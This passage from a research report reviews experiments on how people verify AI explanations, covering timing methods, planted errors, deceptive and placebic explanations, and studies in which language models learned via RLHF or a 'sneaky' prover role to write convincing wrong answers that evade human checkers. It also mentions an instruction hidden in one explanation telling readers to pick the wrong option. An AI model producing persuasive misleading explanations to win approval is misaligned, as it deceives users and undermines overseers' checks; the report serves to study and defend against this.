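| Version | Text of the solution | Layout | Buttons to reveal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original steps | List | No |
| B | Original steps | List | Yes |
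| C | Original steps | Graph | No |
| D | Original steps | Graph | Yes |
| E | New solution with a plan | List | No |

If the graph itself helps, people should locate more errors with C than with A, and more with D than with B. If revealing one step at a time helps, they should locate more with B than with A, and more with D than with C. If regenerating the text makes errors harder to find, they should locate fewer with E than with A. All five versions would need the same colours and summary, or the researcher would again be unable to tell what had helped.

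Half the solutions should be correct, and nobody should see the same problem twice. The planted error in E has to be the same false conversion or calculation as in A, at a similar point in the argument. This may be difficult if the new solution takes a different route, so the researcher should test in advance whether people find the two errors equally hard to spot when each step is shown on its own.

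Such an experiment would need many more judgements than the one with six prompts. Reliably detecting a rise in localisation from 70% to 80% would require about 290 flawed solutions per version. If each participant judged six flawed and six correct solutions in a single format, that would mean about 50 people per version, or 250 in total. The experiment would need somewhat more people than this because judgements by the same person or about the same problem aren't independent. A second set of problems with natural errors would show whether the best version for finding planted mistakes is also the best for finding a model's own.

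## Measuring how long verification takes

An explanation can be useful because it saves time, even if people catch no more errors with it. But researchers can't tell from the time alone whether someone checked the solution, because a person who spots the false conversion in the tile solution at a glance and a person who accepts the solution unread may both finish in five seconds.

### What the clock should cover

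Suppose the AI's explanation of the tile answer appears word by word, as in most chatbots, and the log for one participant reads:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | "60 square feet" appears and the explanation begins |
| 6 | The explanation is complete |
| 20 | The participant opens a unit converter |
| 32 | The participant returns to the solution |
| 41 | The participant marks the solution as wrong |
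| 55 | The participant enters 50 square feet |

The check took 41 seconds from the first word of the explanation to the participant's verdict. Timing from when the explanation is complete gives 35 seconds, and also excluding the look-up gives 23. Timing from the first word until the participant has corrected the error gives 55. The 41 seconds are the best main figure because people read while the text is appearing, and looking something up is part of checking, so an explanation that makes the look-up unnecessary saves time. The last 14 seconds are repair and should be timed separately, because a format that points to the faulty step may shorten the repair without shortening the check.

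The choice of when to start timing can bias a comparison. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations appeared word by word, and the clock started only when the text was complete. About a quarter of the words came after a quarter-second delay and the rest came without one, so 100 words took about six seconds to appear, and any reading people did in that time wasn't counted. For people who saw only the AI's prediction, the clock started as soon as it appeared. People still took much longer with the most persuasive explanations, and the true difference was probably larger than reported.

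Waiting for the system also affects whether people check at all, so researchers should report waiting time separately instead of just subtracting it. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that compared the claims in AI answers with evidence from the source documents. Participants trusted the answers less with the tool than with ordinary citations, but edited them about as much. Slow responses, time pressure and a complicated interface kept them from using the evidence.

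In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered a question themselves before seeing the AI's answer. This design gives researchers two times to record, one before the AI's answer appears and one after. Only the second includes checking the AI's answer, and a single total would hide a change in that second time.

### Self-paced tasks, deadlines and whole sessions

A self-paced task, in which people take as long as they like, comes closest to showing how much checking they choose to do. But that choice depends on pay and stakes as well as the explanation. Participants paid a fixed amount for the task earn more per hour by hurrying. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people making diagnoses with AI support took longer when more was at stake.

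A deadline removes most of that choice, so differences between formats show up mainly in accuracy. Researchers can also fix the total time and count how many items people complete, as in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), where participants classified distorted images. Participants could follow the AI's suggestion or go to a second screen and choose among 16 classes themselves. Following the AI took fewer steps, so people could complete many items either because they were skilled or because they simply accepted its suggestions.

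The length of the whole session is a poor substitute for any of these. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people solved puzzles for 20 minutes, but the median session lasted 37 minutes because it included instructions, practice and questionnaires. Dividing session length by the number of puzzles would have nearly doubled the apparent time per puzzle.

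### Skewed times and unfinished checks

Times are usually skewed because they can't fall below zero, but a few people take several minutes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. The final choice took 13.2 seconds on average, but the median was 5.9 seconds.

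The median better describes a typical check, but the mean is needed to calculate the total time for many checks. Here, checking 100 answers takes 22 minutes, whereas multiplying the median by 100 would give only 10. The wide spread in times also makes differences hard to detect, which may be why Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in time between their four layouts.

Researchers often analyse the logarithm of each time, which keeps a few very long checks from dominating the result and lets them express differences between formats as ratios. Spillner and colleagues found that people took 1.9 times as long with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text, although all three explanations contained the same information. Their model also accounted for differences in participants' speed and in the difficulty of cases.

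Results on a log scale are easy to misread. Spillner and colleagues write that the final choice took 26% longer for every doubling of the time spent on the first choice. If they used natural logarithms throughout, as their other figures suggest, their coefficient of 0.234 means that doubling the time spent on the first choice multiplies the time spent on the final one by 2^0.234, an increase of 18%. The increase would be 26% when the time spent on the first choice grows by a factor of 2.7.

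#### Which times to exclude

A very long response time may include an interruption such as a phone call, and a very short one may be a careless click. Researchers should fix their exclusion rules before they see the data. Otherwise they can choose, even unintentionally, the rule that favours their format. Swaroop and colleagues used a clear rule when they removed people who spent less than 3 seconds on at least three questions. They also removed people who took "much longer" on one question than on the rest, which leaves more room for judgement.

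Marusich and colleagues excluded any trial whose time was more than three standard deviations above the participant's own mean, which removed 145 of 6,400 trials. Each participant had 20 trials. With only ten, the rule could never remove any, because one extreme value raises the mean and the standard deviation so much that it can lie at most 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, however long the trial took.

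#### When time runs out

When checks have a time limit, some may go unfinished. Suppose five people use each of two formats and have 60 seconds per check. With the first format, four people finish after 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds, and one runs out of time. With the second, two finish after 10 and 20 seconds, and three run out of time. If the researcher drops the unfinished checks, the averages are 35 and 15 seconds, so the second format looks more than twice as fast, although most people couldn't finish with it. Counting each unfinished check as 60 seconds raises the averages to 40 and 42 seconds, but both are still too low because those checks would have taken longer than 60 seconds to finish.

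The solution is to treat unfinished checks as censored, recording only that the true time was more than 60 seconds. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can then estimate the share of people who have finished by each moment. The median time is 40 seconds for the first format and over 60 for the second. The method works less well for people who give up before the deadline, because it assumes they would have taken about as long as those who carried on. That is doubtful if they gave up because the explanation confused them.

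#### Right and wrong answers

Average times also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people need 60 seconds to read a correct solution to the end but stop after 40 when they find an error. If half the solutions in a study are wrong, the average is 50 seconds. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the average is 59 seconds.

Saving time is a benefit when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, people may just be accepting the error sooner. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link the steps of a solution to facts in the question. People took about 47 seconds per answer with the highlights and 62 without. These times are averaged over right and wrong answers, though the paper sensibly reports accuracy separately for each.

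### What an extra correct verdict is worth

Suppose people give correct verdicts on 70% of answers with format A, at 40 seconds each, and on 80% with format B, at 60 seconds each. On average, they give 1.05 correct verdicts per minute with A and 0.80 with B, so A is better by this measure.

But A also produces 0.45 wrong verdicts a minute, compared with 0.20 for B. If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a correct one does good, the formats are equally good, since 1.05 − 0.45 and 0.80 − 0.20 are both 0.60. If a wrong verdict does more harm than that, B is better.

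This calculation suits someone with an endless queue of answers to check, but most people have a fixed number. For them, B takes 20 seconds longer per answer and prevents one more wrong verdict in every ten answers, so preventing each one takes 200 seconds. B is therefore better if a wrong verdict would waste more than 200 seconds of the person's time, as it surely would if they had to send back a load of bathroom tiles.

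Correct verdicts per minute is a convenient single score, but it ignores the consequences of errors and rewards guessing. Someone who clicks "right" or "wrong" at random every two seconds averages 15 correct verdicts a minute, far more than people get with A or B. Average time divided by accuracy, another common score, has the same weaknesses because it is the reciprocal of the first (57 seconds per correct verdict for A and 75 for B).

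#### Accuracy at different deadlines

A curve of accuracy against time allowed is more informative. The researcher can plot one by giving people 20, 40, 60 or 90 seconds per answer. If formats A and B lie on the same curve, the people using B were just more careful, and those using A could do as well by slowing down. If B's curve is higher at every deadline, B is the better format however serious an error is. The curves may also cross, for instance if a graph takes half a minute to understand but then makes errors obvious.

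These curves show what people can do in a given time, but not how long they would choose to spend. Someone who would skip an explanation at home may read it in an experiment because there is nothing else to do until the deadline. A curve with four deadlines also requires about four times as many judgements as a single point, and double that if the researcher wants equally precise curves for right and wrong AI answers.

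### AI help under time pressure

Swaroop and colleagues measured two points of this kind for several forms of AI help. Their participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It gave a symptom as the reason for its recommendation. Participants earned 1 point for prescribing the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

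In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time was up. In the table, over-reliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

| AI help | Timer | Average score | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Shown at once | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
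| Shown at once | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When the AI's help appeared immediately, the timer cut the time per alien by almost half and barely changed the score. But people followed far more of the bad recommendations, which a plot of accuracy against time would not show. Their scores held up because following every AI recommendation would have scored 0.70. With a worse AI, the same behaviour would have lowered scores much more.

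In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in every other block. People who had worked under the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so their later untimed blocks were not a fair sample of unhurried work. The main experiment therefore used separate groups.

Experts also seem to rely more on AI when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, the experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

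In about 7% of cases, with or without the countdown, a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the sample had enough tumour cells for a genetic test. The estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it, but each average comes from only 19 cases, so the difference could be chance. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not a countdown.

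Time pressure can also make people less likely to follow the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people were more likely to give up their first decision for the AI's when they had more time. A plausible explanation is that people in a hurry do whatever takes least effort, which is accepting the AI's answer if it's on the screen from the start, but keeping their own if they have already given one. The results for the aliens partly fit this. The timer raised over-reliance by 18 points when help appeared at once and by only 8 when people had answered first, but it didn't lower it.

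### Explanations compared with search results

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran one of the first experiments on whether a chatbot's explanation could replace reading the sources. They used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that others had written to be hard to check, half of them false. Participants were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with ten Wikipedia passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation, which was also much faster to read than the passages.

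| What people saw | Minutes per claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 2.5 | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 1.0 | 87% | 35% |
| Both | 2.7 | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help (49%), even though the explanation looks best on overall accuracy and time. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right, which was 78% of the time in this experiment. By the rates in the table, the passages would lead to more correct verdicts than the explanation if the AI were right less than about 70% of the time.

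Si and colleagues also gave one group ChatGPT's arguments both for and against each claim. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. Overall accuracy fell because the ordinary explanation was usually right.

People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which Si and colleagues take as a sign that people weren't telling them apart. The times alone are weak evidence for this, because a short paragraph takes about as long to read whether it is true or false. The 35% figure is much stronger evidence. Si and colleagues describe the correlation between time and accuracy as weak in every group, but it was −0.54 in the group that saw only the explanation. People in that group who took longer tended to be less accurate, which may be because they found the claims hardest.

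*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer tools. People who checked AI answers against a full PDF were slowest, those with retrieved passages were faster, and those with a language model's help were fastest. The study found no loss of overall accuracy with the faster tools. But 70% of the AI answers were right, so, as in the older experiment, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how people handled the wrong ones.

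### Easy checking or no checking

Participants in a study by Spillner and colleagues spent less than five seconds on the explanations in 45% of cases, although the researchers had expected people to read them. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of the people who saw it did not follow it.

The participants' results don't support the conclusion that they were careless. Final choices made in under 2 seconds were correct 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them. Excluding everyone who missed the instruction would have removed most of the people who were doing the task properly.

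People who already have an answer have little reason to read further once they see that the AI's answer matches. Stopping there saves time in easy cases, but it means they miss mistakes they share with the AI. A participant who had made the same unit mistake in the tile problem would have accepted 60 square feet within seconds, however clearly step 4 showed the error.

Longer times don't guarantee better checking either. Text explanations took people the longest, yet they persuaded those with no experience of AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. When the AI contradicted these people's first choice, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong. In the low-stakes group of *Raising the Stakes*, longer decisions were associated with more resistance to wrong advice but also with less acceptance of right advice. Decision time there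 may partly have measured how inclined people were to disagree with the AI.

#### A change the clock missed

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* shows why researchers need to measure more than time. Its 192 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. They could open links in the model's answer or search the web within the experiment. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other groups saw it for either the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

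People who saw uncertainty for each step opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. Their times and accuracy did not differ significantly from the other groups'. The steps appeared as a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, and people may have studied it instead of looking elsewhere. Showing uncertainty word by word raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% but did not significantly change how often people looked things up.

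The researchers would have missed both effects if they had measured only time and accuracy. Fewer look-ups would have been more efficient if the diagram had let people judge the answers just as well without outside sources. But the diagram came from the same model as the answers and could repeat their mistakes.

#### What the logs can tell

Several kinds of log help to separate a quick check from a skipped one:

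| Log | Sign of checking | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on steps | The person opens step 4 and goes back to step 3 | People can click through without reading |
| Opened sources | The person opens a source and stays on the relevant passage | A good explanation may make sources unnecessary, and a look-up on a phone leaves no trace |
| Gaze | The eyes rest on "120 inches = 12 feet" | Looking at a line isn't the same as understanding it |
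| Leaving the window | The person opens a calculator | The person may be reading email |

These logs are most useful when researchers combine them with the person's verdict on an answer known to be wrong. If someone looks at step 4, rejects the solution and names the false conversion, all within five seconds, the explanation has made checking easy. Someone who accepts the solution just as quickly without looking below "60 square feet" hasn't checked the explanation at all. Without an eye tracker, researchers can use reading speed as a rough test of whether someone read the whole explanation. Most adults read about four words a second, so a person who responds in five seconds can't have read all of a 100-word explanation, although they may have read the one line that mattered.

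Spillner and colleagues suggest eye tracking for future studies but worry that people who know their eyes are being tracked will read more carefully than usual. Buttons that reveal one step at a time record precisely when each step was on the screen, but they can also change what people read. A researcher who wants to know how people normally check could record everyone's clicks and sources in the ordinary interface, and track the gaze of a separate, smaller group. If that group takes much longer or catches many more errors than the rest, the eye tracker has probably changed how they check.

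## Tests with wrong or misleading explanations

People can accept an AI's answer because the explanation gives good reasons, or just because it sounds convincing. To tell which, researchers have to include explanations they know to be empty, wrong or written to persuade.

Suppose people who see only the answer accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while people who also see an explanation accept 80% and 50%. A control group sees the answer with text of the same length and tone that gives no real reason, and accepts 70% and 50%. The presence of text then accounts for a 10-point rise in both rates, and the reasons account only for the other 10 points on right answers. Without the control group, a researcher would have credited the reasons with the whole change.

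Bad explanations differ in what they can reveal:

| Explanation | Example for the tile problem | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | "The area is 60 square feet because that is what the dimensions give" | Whether any text at all raises acceptance |
| Wrong reasons for a right answer | "Six inches is a quarter of a foot, so each tile covers a quarter of a square foot, and 200 tiles cover 50 square feet" | Whether people notice bad reasoning, and what they then do with a good answer |
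| Convincing reasons for a wrong answer | The five steps that lead to 60 | How far a good case for an error raises acceptance of it |

When an explanation gives wrong reasons for a right answer, people's verdicts are hard to interpret. Suppose an AI correctly answers that 200 six-inch square tiles cover 50 square feet, but explains that each tile covers a quarter of a square foot because six inches is a quarter of a foot. Six inches is half a foot, so someone who rejects the answer because of this mistake has read carefully and still given the wrong verdict. Researchers who use such explanations should ask separately whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning is right.

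### Explanations with nothing behind them

Even random highlights, a kind of placebo, raised accuracy in Lai and Tan's hotel-review task. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that "placebic" explanations, which look like justifications but convey no information, could affect trust about as much as real ones.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) got a different result with what they call bogus explanations. Eighty people each heard snippets of ten old Eurovision entries, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time, and they could change their guesses. Half of the participants also saw a reason for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a line of the lyrics that the researchers had picked at random.

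Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 without. The difference isn't significant, and both groups switched in an average of 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had taken longer and scored higher (70% against 63%) before anybody saw the AI's predictions, so its members may have had less reason to switch. The experiment could hardly have detected a persuasive effect with so little switching in either group, and it doesn't show that bogus explanations make people more careful.

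Some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, even though the researchers had told everyone that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed this out in their comments, but one did notice that the explanations contradicted each other. Among the 31 people who filled in a trust questionnaire, those who had seen explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, although they had not followed it more often.

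### Convincing reasons for false claims

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that argue for something false. Each of the 589 American participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Of the participants, 289 saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the other 300 also saw a reason. GPT-3 had written an honest and a deceptive reason for every headline by completing "This is true because..." or "This is false because...".

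The effect sizes come from an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The regression includes interaction terms, so the figures for true headlines may be differences from the effect on false ones, in which case the drops would be about 1.0 and 0.4. Most of the effect came from the wrong verdict, but the deceptive reason clearly added to it.

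Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They hadn't planned this comparison, and suggest the difference may arise because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. A simpler explanation is that people's first ratings were already partly right. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. Comparing only headlines that people first rated near 3 would remove most of this advantage.

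#### When the reason doesn't support the verdict

The researchers also classified each explanation by whether it was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation is true, the verdict must be too. One explanation backed a headline about the expansion plans of Newsmax, an American news channel, with the claim that the channel had supported Donald Trump. This explanation is invalid because Newsmax could have supported Trump without planning to expand.

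People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. If about half of the explanations were invalid, as the researchers intended, a valid one would add roughly 0.5 points to the effect of the verdict alone, and an invalid one about 0.15. People apparently responded to the argument as well as to the presence of text. The effect of validity on true headlines was similar in size but not statistically significant.

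This comparison is weaker than the main one. Each of the 28 headlines had one deceptive explanation, so only about seven false headlines had a valid explanation and about seven had an invalid one, and the two groups of headlines may have differed in other ways. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people logic, but they didn't test any teaching, and people who did better on a test of careful thinking weren't significantly better protected. A valid argument from false premises, like the last step of the tile solution, also passes a purely logical check.

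### Bad reasoning and confident wording

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each checked six answers to factual questions, and every answer came with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either correct or flawed, and it ended with a confident sentence, an unsure one or neither. Everyone saw all six combinations. The reasoning appeared immediately for 23 people, after a short delay for 22, and only after a button press for the other 23.

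| Condition | Answers accepted | Confidence in the decision (1–7) | Trust in the information (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 5.77 | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 5.47 | 3.81 |
| Confident sentence | 96% | 5.96 | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 5.59 | 3.97 |
| Unsure sentence | 84% | 5.31 | 3.75 |

One sentence about the AI's certainty changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, more than the 8-point difference in acceptance between correct and flawed reasoning. The researchers had attached each kind of certainty sentence equally often to correct and flawed reasoning, so it gave no information about whether the reasoning was correct.

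The example in the paper suggests that the 8-point drop reflects poor calibration. Asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the AI correctly answers no, but its reasoning places Miami first in California and then on the Atlantic. If the other questions followed this pattern, everyone who rejected an answer because of its reasoning rejected a correct answer. Most people probably knew where Miami is and accepted the answer on that basis, so the results are weak evidence about questions that people can't answer themselves.

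Sun and colleagues write that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than having no reasoning would, but every participant had access to reasoning, so the experiment can't show this. They found no significant effect of when the reasoning appeared, but with 22 or 23 people per group and acceptance between 88% and 95%, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### When people's approval is the training target

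Researchers chose the bad explanations in these experiments, but a language model could also learn to write misleading ones without anybody intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first to produce outputs with high predicted approval. If people approve of some wrong answers that come with convincing arguments, the training rewards the model for arguing convincingly for wrong answers.

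Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are very old by now. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without being told which they were seeing.

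One version of the question-answering model learned from judgements about this specific task, and the other from general preferences expressed by users of a chatbot comparison website. For the programs, the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Training | Approval rose by | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
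|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in how difficult the errors were to spot can't easily explain the rise. People tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of a student's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but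 failed the student's first test.

The time limit was three minutes, but a typical passage would take about 15 minutes to read, so people had to rely heavily on the model's argument and quotations.

#### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. In the forum version of their critique, they acknowledge that their evidence isn't comprehensive.

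The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary training produces misleading models. Regardless of how these models were trained, people did accept many more wrong outputs from them. The experiment is therefore useful evidence that people's accuracy with one model's explanations may not carry over to another's, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

Later work supports the general concern but doesn't settle the dispute. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a shopping-advice test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements that mislead. These are measures of what the model wrote, not of how well people judged it. *RLHS* (2025) instead used feedback given in hindsight, after a simulation of what the AI's advice would lead to. In a study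 with people, the resulting model actually helped them more than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and they later rated it higher.

Human approval may also be a less stable target than it seems. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared texts and failed to notice 91% of the cases in which the researcher secretly swapped their stated preference.

### Training explanations to be checkable

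Developers can instead reward a model for solutions that a less capable checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A much larger one, the prover, earns rewards for writing solutions that convince the verifier. These solutions must be correct when the prover is in its helpful role and incorrect when it is in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrain the verifier on a mixture that includes the new solutions and start another round.

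Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them all, while no prover of the same kind can write an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts. Kirchner and colleagues call the first condition completeness and the second soundness, and real models don't meet either one perfectly.

One late sneaky solution calculates how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet of wall if a gallon covers 400 square feet. It divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, and rounds up to four gallons. The correct quotient is 2.875, which rounds up to three gallons. The method and the rest of the arithmetic are fine, much as in the tile solution.

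To find out whether this helps people and not only small models, the researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. They left out four contractors whose judgements were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

A prover trained only to get the right answer solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer and almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people made nearly twice as many errors with these solutions as with less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round, until its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training. By then it also solved many more problems than at the start, but fewer than the prover trained only for right answers,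 a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax".

Kirchner and colleagues also report in the abstract that people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. The evidence is a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month. The contractors may have become tired or learned from practice, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. The sneaky solutions are still useful as a supply of subtle errors that nobody had to write by hand.

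*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using two models to avoid the tax. One learns to find correct answers, and a separate "translator" learns to turn its solutions into a checkable form. The paper reports more legible solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leaves tests with people to future work. Those tests matter because rewriting may hide errors, as Zhu and colleagues' results suggest.

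### Persuasion with an opponent

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

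The researchers selected 21 judges from 30 people for their agreement with others and the quality of their reasons. The judges made 953 judgements in the final test. They were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. They were also better calibrated with debates. In debates where the judge didn't take part, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those confident judgements were correct.

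Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were without training them. Each model wrote several arguments, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. When the judges were language models, their verdicts were correct more often with more persuasive debaters, but less often with more persuasive consultants. Selecting for persuasion is therefore less dangerous when an opponent can reply, at least if the quotations are genuine. Without the quotation check, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Palod and colleagues' dual explanations, by contrast, give the cases for and against without rebuttals.

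### Measures that become targets

Any measure in this report could serve as a training target. A company might reward a model whenever test users find its errors quickly, or keep whichever explanation format gets the best score. After that, a good score is weaker evidence that the explanations help people, a problem often called Goodhart's law.

Choosing the format with the highest score out of many inflates that score through luck alone. Suppose people locate 80% of errors with each of 20 formats, and a test with 100 flawed solutions per format has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The highest score will be about 87.5% on average. In a second test with new participants, the chosen format would score about 80% on average.

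Retesting a model after training requires new errors as well as new participants. The model may have learned to avoid or expose only the errors in the original test, leaving others hidden. It may also have learned the habits that most checkers share. The students in Wen and colleagues' pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program that handled only simple cases would probably get past a new group of students too. Some of the new errors should be mistakes the model makes after training, and others should come from a deliberate search for errors that checkers miss.

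In one version of their training, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. They ran each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool, but in the ten-person pilot, people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions from later rounds. A method that works with an automatic checker therefore still needs to be tested with people.

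The usual checks on a reward model may not help either. Wu deliberately corrupted the preference labels used for training. Making a sixth to a third of them wrong halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the standard accuracy score.

### Are deliberately bad explanations unrealistic?

The objection that no company would ship an AI that gives empty reasons or argues for known falsehoods matters little for tests with empty explanations. Doctors compare drugs with sugar pills to find out how much of an improvement is due to the drug. Comparing a real explanation with an empty one similarly shows how much of its effect is due to its content, provided that the two match in length and tone.

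Language models can produce convincing arguments for wrong answers without being asked to deceive, because a model that has made a mistake usually explains it as fluently as a correct answer. The five steps of the tile solution, for example, could come from an honest attempt.

The objection is stronger when it concerns how often such explanations occur and how convincing they are. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 write five deceptive explanations per headline, ranked them automatically and discarded unsuitable ones, so the explanations they used were probably more convincing than average. Their AI also gave the wrong verdict half the time, which may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users. These experiments estimate how people respond to a misleading explanation, but the overall harm also depends on how many such explanations people see.

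Suppose people accept 70% of wrong answers that come with a very convincing argument. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a tenth of its errors come with such an argument, people will accept a convincingly argued error in 0.35% of all cases. If training for approval raised the share of errors with such an argument to half, the figure would rise to 1.75%, even with the same error rate.

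## Pooled results and observations from actual use

Many experiments on explanations are too small to support firm conclusions on their own. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, which can reveal effects that each one would miss. Researchers can also study records of people checking AI work in their jobs, where decisions have real consequences but there are usually no known correct answers to compare them with.

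### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, an experiment had to report how well people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI performed. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effects.

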